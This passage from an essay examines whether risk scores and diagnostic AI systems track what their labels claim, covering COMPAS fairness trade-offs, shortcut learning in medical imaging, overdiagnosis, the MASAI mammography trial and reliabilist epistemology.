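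If two groups have different base rates but the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates have to differ. Take two invented groups of 1,000 people, and a tool that finds 60% of those who go on to have a new arrest and is right in 60% of its flags:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New arrests | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 80 |
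| Predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 80 of 800, or 10% |

Among people who don't reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The developers could raise group B's false positive rate to 40%, the same as group A's, by wrongly flagging 240 more people. But then only 120 of group B's 440 flags (27%) would be correct, and a judge would have to interpret a flag differently for each group.

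In Broward County, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in ProPublica's data were arrested again, so no adjustment to the cut-off could have satisfied both sides completely. The imbalance can lead to unequal sentences. Suppose a judge gave one year to everyone rated low risk and three years to everyone else. Among defendants who would not have been arrested again, black defendants would serve about five months longer on average than white defendants.

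Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that give probabilities. Unless the scores predict perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate, they cannot meet three conditions at once: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. Replacing COMPAS with a judge's own estimates would not avoid the problem, because the result applies to human predictions too.

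ProPublica and Northpointe both treated "high risk" as a prediction of a new arrest within two years, and both could accept the same table of results. But ProPublica asked how many of the people who were not rearrested had been labeled high risk, while Northpointe asked how many of the people labeled high risk were not rearrested. A more precise definition of "high risk" would not resolve this difference.

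Northpointe's standard is more closely tied to meaning. Kleinberg and colleagues describe calibration as requiring that scores "mean what they claim to mean" in each group, and a judge who reads a label the same way for every defendant needs something like that. But even when a label means the same thing for everyone, one group can bear most of the burden of its errors. Whether that is acceptable is a moral question that a theory of content cannot settle.

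Both sides also used arrests to measure reoffending. Suppose 30 out of every 100 flagged people in each of two groups are arrested again, so the flag looks equally accurate for both. If police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first group and three-quarters in the second, then 60 out of every 100 flagged people reoffended in the first group and 40 in the second. The flag would meet Northpointe's standard of fairness for predicting arrests but not for predicting crime.

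### People against formulas

The risk-assessment tool COMPAS is not very accurate. ProPublica found that when only one of two defendants is arrested again, COMPAS rates that defendant as riskier about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Only 20% of the people it predicted would commit a violent crime did so.

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with ordinary people. They recruited 400 participants online and showed each of them short descriptions, including age, sex and criminal record, of 50 defendants from the Broward County data. The participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years and were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also built a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, and it was right about 67% of the time. Justice Abrahamson had already cited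 a study in which sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Jerry Lin and colleagues repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly the same result. But formulas beat people on the three other datasets they tested. The gap was particularly wide when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback, so Dressel and Farid's experiment, which provided it, probably overstated human accuracy. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* (2026) adds that people naturally but wrongly expect most of those who have recently been violent to be violent again, and that a valid risk assessment can correct this error.

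*Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 review, found that simple statistical models predicted reoffending about as well as complex ones. One likely reason is that much of what leads to a new arrest, such as losing a job or meeting an old friend, happens after someone calculates the score.

The 400 participants all had the concept of reoffending, but the two-fact formula, which uses only age and number of convictions, predicted slightly better who would reoffend. Having the concept gave the participants no advantage in prediction, though it would let them notice relevant facts that formulas leave out, such as that a defendant has since lost the use of both legs.

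### What judges do with the scores

The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2019) studied Virginia, which introduced risk scores for people convicted of certain non-violent crimes. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

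Age was part of the explanation. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they tend to get high scores, but judges were systematically lenient with them. This leniency would be a mistake if judges were trying only to predict crime, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac therefore warn that earlier studies may have overestimated how badly judges predict reoffending, by treating deliberate leniency as a prediction error.

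The United States uses risk scores well beyond COMPAS. According to *Algorithmic fairness* (2025), judges and parole boards have relied on them increasingly over the past decade. Federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN, which Congress required under the First Step Act of 2018. It predicts whether prisoners will be arrested again or returned to federal custody within three years of release. Prisoners with low scores can leave prison earlier by using credits they earn for taking part in programmes.

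Probation officers in England and Wales use the Offender Assessment System (OASys), including when they write reports for judges. One of its components estimates the chance of "proven" reoffending from a person's age, sex and criminal record. An offence counts as proven if it leads to a conviction or a formal caution. Unlike a count of arrests, this measure leaves out innocent people whom police arrest and release, but it also misses more of the people who did reoffend. In April 2025 the *Guardian* reported that the Ministry of Justice was also studying whether official data could identify people likely to commit murder. The ministry said the project was for research only.

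### Risk and desert

Even a perfect prediction of reoffending would give a judge only part of what is needed to choose a sentence. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin lists four purposes of a sentence: deterring crime, reforming the offender, keeping the offender away from the public, and retribution, or deserved punishment. Risk matters a great deal to reform and public protection but is irrelevant to retribution, which depends on what the person did. The court concluded that a risk score is a "poor fit" for deciding how long a sentence should be.

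Several facts that raise a risk score are no reason to blame the defendant. A defendant did not choose to have a parent in jail. Men reoffend more often than women, and the court accepted that including sex makes the scores more accurate, but few people think a man deserves a longer sentence than a woman for the same burglary. Age is a bigger problem, because being young can raise a defendant's score while making them less to blame. ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get a medium or high score as middle-aged defendants with otherwise similar records.

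As with credit scores, people may also mistake "high risk" for a moral judgment. A judge who hears the label just after a list of the defendant's crimes could count it against the defendant's character, even while knowing exactly what the score predicts.

Some philosophers and lawyers propose a compromise in which what an offender deserves determines the range of acceptable sentences, and the judge uses risk to choose a sentence within it. Nobody would then serve more than they deserve. Judges also have to consider public safety, and without a score they would have to guess the risk. But if a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old commit a burglary together and the range is one to three years, the 19-year-old may get three years for being a higher risk, and the 45-year-old only one. Most people would probably hold the older burglar more to blame. The compromise works better if the judge chooses the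 length of both sentences on other grounds and uses the scores to decide how closely to supervise each burglar after release.

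## Do diagnostic systems track cancer and other disease?

Doctors can check a diagnosis more reliably than banks can check a loan refusal or courts can check a prediction of reoffending. Lucie can't prove that she would have repaid a mortgage the bank never gave her, and no record lists every crime that people commit after leaving prison. But if a program calls a mole malignant, a surgeon can remove it and a pathologist can examine its cells. If the program calls the mole harmless, doctors can see whether the patient later falls ill. Developers can use these results as training labels, so the disease itself helps determine the labels. On theories that say a system's concepts get their content from its training, a classifier that learned from biopsies has a much better claim to share the concept of cancer than SmartCredit has to share the concept of creditworthiness.

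Biopsies are an imperfect check. Doctors mostly biopsy what already looks suspicious, so a tumour nobody suspected may enter the data as healthy tissue, much as lenders have no repayment records for people they refused. A biopsy result is also a person's judgement.

### How often pathologists agree

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) asked 115 American pathologists to diagnose 60 breast biopsies each, from a collection of 240. A panel of three experts had already agreed on a diagnosis for every case. The categories, from least to most serious, were benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer.

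| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed | Chose something more serious | Chose something less serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Agreement is probably higher in ordinary practice, because the pathologists in the study saw only one slide per patient and could not order extra stains or ask a colleague, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases of atypia and DCIS. But the panel's members were also unanimous on only 180 of the 240 cases before they discussed them, and Elmore and colleagues know of no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' later health better than the other pathologists' do.

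*Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures showing that pathologists who looked again at biopsies they had diagnosed months earlier repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS cases and only 53% of atypia cases. If pathologists disagreed about atypia only because each had a slightly different concept of it, each should still apply their own concept consistently. So much of the disagreement seems to come from borderline cases that the same person may call either way. Elmore and colleagues point out that the categories impose boundaries on what is really a continuum.

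A classifier has to learn those boundaries from people. In *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures*, three experienced pathologists agreed on the labels for 240 digital slides. The choice of pathologists hardly matters for invasive cancer, because almost any competent panel would supply the same labels. But a network that matches its labels for atypia perfectly may have learned where those three pathologists drew the line. This puts the network closer to SmartCredit's position than the phrase "confirmed by biopsy" suggests.

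### Cancers that never cause harm

Even a diagnosis that every pathologist accepts may not tell a patient whether the disease will harm her. Some tumours look like cancer under the microscope but would never have caused symptoms. Finding one is called overdiagnosis. *Lost in digitization* explains that this differs from a false positive because the abnormality does meet the pathologist's criteria for the disease.

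The physicians Adewole Adamson and Gilbert Welch argued in 2019 that this leaves machine learning without a gold standard. In an explanation quoted by Healthcare IT News, they said doctors and patients care about a process in which a tumour grows, causes symptoms and kills if untreated, but pathologists define cancer by how cells and tissue look at one moment. Algorithms trained on pathologists' labels will be more consistent than people, they wrote, but "won't necessarily be closer to the truth" about which tumours are dangerous. They proposed training algorithms to recognise an intermediate category between cancer and not cancer.

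Nobody can observe overdiagnosis directly, because doctors treat nearly every cancer they find and never learn how it would have developed untreated. In *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort*, Ryser, Lange and colleagues (2022) estimated how common it is from the records of 35,986 women. They fitted a model of how long tumours stay hidden and how many never progress, then combined it with the risk of dying from other causes. For women screened every two years between 50 and 74, they estimated that 15.4% of the cancers found by screening are overdiagnosed, with a plausible range of 9.4% to 26.5%. A British study estimated a much lower rate of 3.7%, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*.

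In the American estimate, 6.1% of cases involve a tumour that would never have progressed, and another 9.3% involve one that would have progressed, but the woman would have died of something else first. No examination of the tumour could identify this second, larger group, because whether these cancers cause harm depends on how long the woman lives. Two women aged 50 and 74 could have identical tumours, and only the younger one might live long enough to be harmed by hers. Whether a cancer will cause harm therefore depends on both the tumour and the patient, just as default depends on both the loan and the borrower.

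When a program flags a tumour that looks like cancer but will never do harm, it is right if "cancer" means tissue with a certain appearance and wrong if it means a tumour that will do harm. Chemistry could settle what "water" had referred to all along because the liquid in the rivers had one underlying nature. That example doesn't help to choose between the two definitions of cancer, because they pick out different sets of tumours and both are medically useful.

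### Is the mildest prostate cancer cancer?

Doctors disagree about whether the lowest of the five grades of prostate cancer, grade group 1, should be called cancer. Two pathologists, Ming Zhou and Rajal Shah, debate the question in CAP Today's *Experts debate the pros and cons of a ‘noncancer’ nomenclature change* (2025). Under the microscope, the cells look just like those of higher grades. They infiltrate the surrounding tissue and share many of the same molecular changes. Yet in a study of more than 14,000 men whose removed prostates contained only this grade, none died of the disease or had cancer in the lymph nodes.

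Zhou agrees that grade group 1 is cancer but wants to call it something like "prostatic neoplasm", because the word "cancer" frightens men into surgery and radiation they don't need. Shah would accept a noncancer label after a pathologist has examined the whole prostate, but not after a biopsy, since the needle may have missed something worse. Zhou and Shah seem to agree on nearly all the biology, so they mostly disagree about what effect the label should have on patients.

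In a survey of specialist pathologists, 82% of 196 respondents opposed removing the label "cancer" from grade group 1 prostate tumours, the lowest grade. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Not All Low-Grade Prostate Cancers Are Low Risk* (2025) describes a study of about 117,000 men with grade group 1 biopsies. Roughly one in six had higher-risk disease once researchers also considered blood tests and tumour size. In favour of renaming, UCLA Health's *Should lowest-risk prostate ‘cancer’ still be called cancer?* reports a model in which the change causes 452 extra deaths a year among American men who stop attending check-ups, but prevents 2,835 by making others more willing to be screened. The model relies on guesses about how people would react to a new name. Fifty experts who met to discuss the question reached no final conclusion, according to NEJM Clinician.

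The criteria for grading prostate lesions have changed over time. *Low‐risk prostate lesions* (Semsarian, Ma and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which pathologists applied current criteria to cases first diagnosed between 1985 and 1995. They gave 66% a higher grade than the original pathologist had, and 3% a lower one. A program trained on the old diagnoses would have learned to assign the old grades.

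In Cappelen and Dever's example, a cancer detector's categories drift while the doctors keep theirs. A mismatch can also arise when doctors change their categories. If pathologists stopped classifying grade group 1 as cancer next year, a program trained this year would still label it "cancer". On a theory that training fixes the content of the program's output, the label would still be true in its old sense, but readers would misunderstand it. A hospital would have to retrain the program or at least change the label.

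### Rulers, ink and hospital scanners

Unsettled concepts are a problem for both people and machines. A different problem is that some diagnostic systems have learned shortcuts that no doctor would mistake for disease.

In 2018, Akhila Narla and colleagues at Stanford reported that their skin-cancer classifier seemed more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. In the training photographs, lesions shown with rulers were more often malignant, presumably because dermatologists measure the lesions that worry them.

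Julia Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a similar suspicion about the purple ink that doctors use to mark moles before surgery. They gave a commercial classifier images of the same 130 lesions without ink, with ink, and with the ink cropped out.

| Images | Harmless moles called malignant (of 107) | Melanomas detected (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 17 | 22 |
| With ink | 58 | 23 |
| Ink cropped out | 3 | 23 |

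The moles were the same in the first two rows, so the ink must have caused the 41 additional false alarms. The last row suggests that the program was also good at recognising melanoma when the picture contained little else. It had probably learned about both moles and ink.

Chest X-rays contain subtler clues, including signs of where they were taken. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia using images from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where 1% did. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions but 0.82 on images from a third. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient,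 without looking at the lungs, would have scored 0.86 on the original two. A separate network trained to identify which institution an image came from was right more than 99.9% of the time. Maps of the influential parts of the image highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place beside patients to mark left and right.

The same thing happened during the pandemic, when developers often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and those of other people from another. Alex DeGrave and colleagues (2021) built such a system, and its AUC fell from 0.995 on images from familiar sources to 0.70 on images from elsewhere. They traced the problem by mapping which pixels mattered, generating versions of each X-ray that the system would classify differently, and editing images by hand. Text markers at the edge of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders affected the result.

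In each case somebody discovered the shortcut by changing the ink, the hospital or the markers while leaving the disease alone.

### What audits find in newer systems

Those systems are no longer current, and developers now know to look for rulers and hospital tokens, but recent audits still find related problems. Many current pathology tools build on foundation models, large networks that have already learned general patterns from huge numbers of tissue images. Edwin de Jong, Eric Marcus and Jonas Teuwen (2025) examined ten of these models and found that all ten strongly represented which medical centre an image came from. Biological features outweighed the features of the centre in only one model, and only slightly. This doesn't prove that a diagnostic tool built on such a model will use the hospital as a shortcut, since a network can contain information that it never uses. But the tool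 could use that information if the hospital happens to predict the labels.

Shih-Yen Lin and colleagues (2025) found that pathology models performed unequally across demographic groups in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks they tested. Training the models differently removed most of the gap, so the failures seem correctable, at least when someone has checked for them.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares two versions of a mammography program. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, which are found after a screening that detected nothing, the figure stayed at about 45%. Many interval cancers may have been invisible or absent at screening, in which case no program could have flagged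 them. But the same pattern would appear if the program were getting better at predicting what radiologists notice. Testing which explanation is right requires cancers that radiologists missed, which are the hardest to collect.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

A system can also learn to predict its label accurately and still mislead. In the 1990s, researchers trained systems on the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could treat the lowest-risk patients at home (Caruana et al., 2015). One system produced rules that people could read, including a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

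The rule matched the data, since asthma patients did die less often under the care they were getting. But the hospitals wanted to know who would be safe without that care, and a hospital that sent asthma patients home because of the rule would have killed some of them. The most accurate system in the project was a neural network, which had presumably learned the same pattern without making it visible. The researchers decided it was too risky to use on patients because it might contain other such patterns that nobody had spotted.

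Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The score predicted the cost of a patient's care in the following year about equally well for black and white patients. But hospitals and insurers spent roughly $1,800 a year less on a black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. At the score where enrolment was automatic, black patients had on average 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. If the programme had enrolled equally sick people equally often, the share of black patients among those enrolled would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

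Obermeyer and colleagues could discover this because they had patients' diagnoses and test results as well as their scores. Anyone who had checked the score only against costs would have found it accurate. When the researchers and the manufacturer trained a version to predict a new label that combined illness and cost, the difference in illness between black and white patients with the same score shrank by 84%.

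The score tracked a real property of patients, and one could reasonably say it meant "will be expensive". The hospitals read it as "is in great need of care". High costs and great need usually go together, like default and loss in the mortgage example, but people who get less treatment than they need can have low costs despite great need.

### The MASAI trial

A large trial in Sweden contrasts with these failures. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram from the country's national screening programme. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to a system in which an AI program first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

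*Augmentation or erosion* summarises an early analysis of the first 80,033 women, which was inconclusive about whether the program helped find more cancers. The difference was clear once researchers had counted everyone. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.0 without it, while the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

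Finding more cancer isn't necessarily a benefit if some of it is harmless, so the main test was how many interval cancers appeared in the two years or so after screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, published the results in January:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
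|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total found either at screening or in the interval afterwards.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. Chance could easily explain that difference, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had designed the trial to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it did.

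The improvement in sensitivity has stronger statistical support but is harder to interpret. With the program, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, those found between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced at the next screening or later, or never. Even if all 1.4 were harmless and interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would have risen from about 74% to 78% (6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76)).

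This extreme case is unlikely. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the extra cancers point to a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those in situ, which are more likely to stay harmless. However, overdiagnosed cancers would often be small and not have spread, too. Another round of screening would help, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the same women next time if the program mostly found dangerous ones early.

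The trial is good evidence that the program's score tracks breast cancer as radiologists and pathologists identify it. The scores determined which examinations only one radiologist read. If they had tracked differences between scanners or hospitals instead of the disease, some of the cancers that a second radiologist would have caught should have turned up as interval cancers. Randomisation makes it unlikely that a difference between the two groups of women hid an increase in interval cancers.

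But the trial tested radiologists working with a program, so it doesn't show how the program would do alone. It also doesn't show whether the score would be as reliable in other settings. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) notes that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists and no data on ethnicity. Nor did the trial measure deaths. Kristina Lång, who led it, told Live Science that interval cancers are a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. That is plausible, but substituting one measure for another in this way has gone wrong elsewhere. The result would also be the same whether the score meant "cancer" or "a radiologist would want to see this again", as long as the two coincide in Swedish clinics.

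### Language models as diagnosticians

A mammography program checks one kind of image for breast cancer, while a language model used for diagnosis has the more open-ended task of working out what might be wrong with a patient from a history, an examination and a few test results.

Diagnostic systems can do very well on written test cases. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step puzzles, in which the solver had to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. Their best system, built on OpenAI's o3, was right in up to 85.5% of cases. Experienced doctors averaged 20%, but they weren't allowed to look anything up or consult a colleague, as they could in practice. Every patient in these cases had something unusual, so the test couldn't measure how often a model would wrongly diagnose a rare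 disease in a healthy person.

Results from real clinics are more modest. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool, based on an OpenAI model, that warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries. Because the study judged diagnoses by the reviewers' opinions, it is weaker evidence about disease than a study that used biopsies or two years of follow-up.

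Patients who consult a chatbot may benefit less. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full description, the language models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no more often than people using their usual methods. Users often left out important symptoms and didn't always pick the right suggestion from the replies. Even if a model's word "meningitis" refers to meningitis, the user needs to understand the disease somewhat as a doctor does to know that a stiff neck is worth mentioning.

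The models in that experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for information a user has left out. Reliance on shortcuts may be more persistent. Yu Gu and colleagues (2025) tested leading models, including GPT-5, on medical questions that came with images. With the images removed, the models still answered many of the questions correctly, including some that seemed to require a picture. The wording of the question or the list of possible answers must have given them enough information. A hospital can run a similar test of whether a model is reading its scans by swapping in another patient's scan and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

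## Is a reliable record enough without shared concepts?

A hospital can test a diagnostic program against biopsies, follow up the patients the program cleared, and swap scans to see whether the diagnosis changes. The hospital would then know a good deal about how well the program works, and may see little point in also asking whether the program has the concept of cancer. Alfred, the sceptical engineer in Cappelen and Dever's dialogue, would say the hospital doesn't need to ask.

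### The program as a tool

Alfred accepts that people talk about what a program "says", but he thinks this is loose talk, like saying that a car doesn't want to start. In his view, the program only turns some numbers into others. If anyone says that a mole is malignant, it is the doctor who reads the output and tells the patient, or the programmer who chose the word on the screen. The program is their tool, and engineers don't need a theory of what it means, just as doctors don't need a theory of what a stethoscope means.

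The bank's decision to refuse Lucie is awkward for Alfred because no person assessed her. The programmers had never heard of her, and the bank's staff might not learn of her case until she complained. But Alfred could answer that the bank told her she was a poor risk by setting up the system in advance, much as a shop can use a sign on a timer to tell customers it is closed.

The philosopher in the dialogue has a better objection, which is that this view gives the programmer too much power. Suppose a network detects malignant moles, and a programmer changes the display to show a verdict of murder whenever it would have shown "malignant". The network would plainly still be responding to moles, but if the programmer's choice settled what the output was about, it would now be judging murder cases.

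The example refutes the idea that an output is about whatever the programmer chooses, but Alfred can still deny that the network's output has a content of its own. He can say that the words on the screen are about murder because they are English words, and that they are worthless because a malignant mole is no evidence of murder. On this reply, people need a dependable connection between the network's output and the world. This is No-Content-Just-Evidence, the view that a doctor uses an output as evidence, as she would use a rash. It needs an account of when such evidence is good enough to believe.

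### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed an account of this kind for computer simulations, which run through far more steps than any person could check. They start from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's illustration, if a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. This is true whether or not anyone knows how the machine works. Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, holds that researchers are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable program.

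Unlike Goldman, who did not require believers to show that their process is reliable, Durán and Formanek ask for reasons when someone claims that a program is reliable, and they suggest four ways to find them. Developers can compare the program's results with known solutions and with measurements. They can build models with quite different structures and see whether they agree, as epidemiologists did when they compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. They can examine the history of successes and failures, and they can consult experts, though Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion rather weak evidence by itself. Each of these methods has to be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

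Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the view to medicine. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, hospital staff can justifiably believe that a dose is right without knowing how the program calculated it. They doubt that explanations would remove the problem of opacity, because an explanation of a network often comes from a second program, and the user then needs a reason to believe that the second program describes the first correctly. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, adds that scientists who generalise from evidence always risk being wrong, so demanding full transparency from AI may hold it to an unusually strict standard.

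Trust then depends on getting the record right, which reliabilists don't always do. Durán and Jongsma call COMPAS "a highly accurate AI system", although it was right about only 65% of defendants when Dressel and Farid compared it with ordinary people. *Response*, a 2026 reply to Durán and Jongsma, objects that they conflate distinct technical ideas and ignore the methods engineers already use for safety-critical systems. A reliabilist can easily accept the complaint about methods, since those methods would be further ways to establish reliability.

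In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) want to amend the theory. They think reliability belongs to the program and its user together, because the program doesn't form the user's beliefs. They describe a robot that police officers might steer through a suspected bomb laboratory. If the screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more cautious. The same output can therefore lead one person to a justified belief and another to an unjustified one.

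Schmidt and Blatt also argue that how reliable a process must be depends on the moral stakes. An 8% error rate would be very good for recommending films and alarming for setting chemotherapy doses. Few users could work out the error rate themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt think most people will have to depend on independent certification.

### Treatments that nobody understands

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has always worked in roughly the way reliabilists describe. As *Black-box assisted medical decisions* summarises his argument, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and researchers still can't explain why lithium stabilises mood. Patients were still right to take both drugs. The article opposes relying on opaque programs in medicine, but it treats London's point as the best objection to its own position.

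London also thinks that explanations can do harm. Surgeons once removed the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue from women with breast cancer because they had a plausible theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. He concludes that, because medical theories often fail, doctors should care more about whether someone has carefully tested a treatment or a program than about whether anyone can explain it.

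This is a strong argument against refusing all opaque systems, but drugs and networks differ in how well test results hold in new settings. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, quotes the reply that people often expect a drug trial's results to hold outside the trial, while a network can do much worse at another hospital in the same city. Drug trials can mislead too, since patients in a clinic are often older or sicker than those in the trial. Still, a pharmacist at the second hospital can check that the tablets contain lithium, while the hospital can't so easily check that a network is responding to the same thing in the hospital's X-rays as in the test X-rays.

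*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between not knowing how a network learns and not knowing what it has learned. Ignorance about lithium is mostly of the "how" kind, since doctors know what they are giving and what it does for patients. A hospital that doesn't know whether its network learned to detect pneumonia or metal tokens lacks the more basic knowledge of what the network has learned.

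### Property S

Cappelen and Dever's main argument against No-Content-Just-Evidence depends on our not knowing what a network has learned. Their stop sign detector responds to some property S that went with stop signs in training. They think that a view on which the detector's outputs have no content gives no reason to expect S to go with stop signs in new photographs.

Research on underspecification makes the worry more precise. A problem is underspecified if the data leave several different solutions equally good. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, illustrated this with the early days of an epidemic. Let β be the number of people whom each infected person infects per day at the start, and let D be the number of days for which people stay infectious. In a standard model, infections at first grow at a rate of

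β − 1/D

per day. With invented numbers, two very different diseases can look the same:

| | β | D | Early growth rate | Largest share of people infected at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease A | 0.2 | 10 days | 0.1 | 15% |
| Disease B | 0.6 | 2 days | 0.1 | 1.5% |

A forecaster who fits the model to the first few weeks of cases cannot tell which disease is spreading, and the possible peaks differ by a factor of ten. The forecaster needs a different kind of evidence, such as how long patients stay infectious, because more data of the same kind won't help.

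D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of image classifiers that differed only in random choices, such as the starting weights. The classifiers did almost equally well on ordinary test pictures but differed much more on pixelated ones. Networks that read photographs of the retina also diverged when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data, and networks that identified skin conditions diverged across skin types. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* notes that even the order in which a network receives its training data can affect the result. So two hospitals could buy networks with the same design, training data and test score, and only one of the networks might work with a new camera.

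### An example: when the applicants change

The same thing can happen in lending. Suppose a bank tests two programs on 1,000 old applicants, 900 of them employees and 100 freelancers. Program A judges both groups equally well. Program B has learned to rely on a regular salary, which is a good sign in employees but says little about freelancers. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Program A correct | Program B correct |
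|---|---|---|
| 900 employees | 828 (92%) | 855 (95%) |
| 100 freelancers | 92 (92%) | 65 (65%) |
| All 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 920 (92%) |

The bank sees two programs that are right 92% of the time and picks B because it is cheaper. Then a large local employer closes, many of its workers start freelancing, and half of the next 1,000 applicants are freelancers:

| | Program A correct | Program B correct |
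|---|---|---|
| 500 employees | 460 (92%) | 475 (95%) |
| 500 freelancers | 460 (92%) | 325 (65%) |
| All 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 800 (80%) |

Neither program has changed, and each performs exactly as well with employees and with freelancers as it did before. The bank's 92% figure for program B was true, but it depended partly on who used to apply.

A reliabilist has good answers to this. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) describes reliability as a tendency to produce true outputs, not just a track record, and cites the idea that a reliable instrument would do well over an appropriate range of cases. If that range includes freelancers, program B was never very reliable, and the bank had failed to notice. The remedy is more testing. If the bank checks 400 of its new applicants, it should expect B to be right on 320 of them, give or take 16, a result it could hardly confuse with the 368 expected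 at 92% accuracy.

Fresh samples take too long in lending. If "default" means falling 90 days behind within two years, the bank will lend on bad advice for two years before the results are in, and it will never learn about the people it refused. It could find out sooner by watching its inputs, since the rise in freelancers from 10% to 50% is visible on the day they apply. It could also have found the 65% by splitting its original results by occupation. But both shortcuts work only if someone at the bank thinks of occupation, and nobody at Mount Sinai would have thought to list "metal token" beside age and sex. Fresh random samples are slower but more dependable, because nobody has to guess in advance which factor matters.

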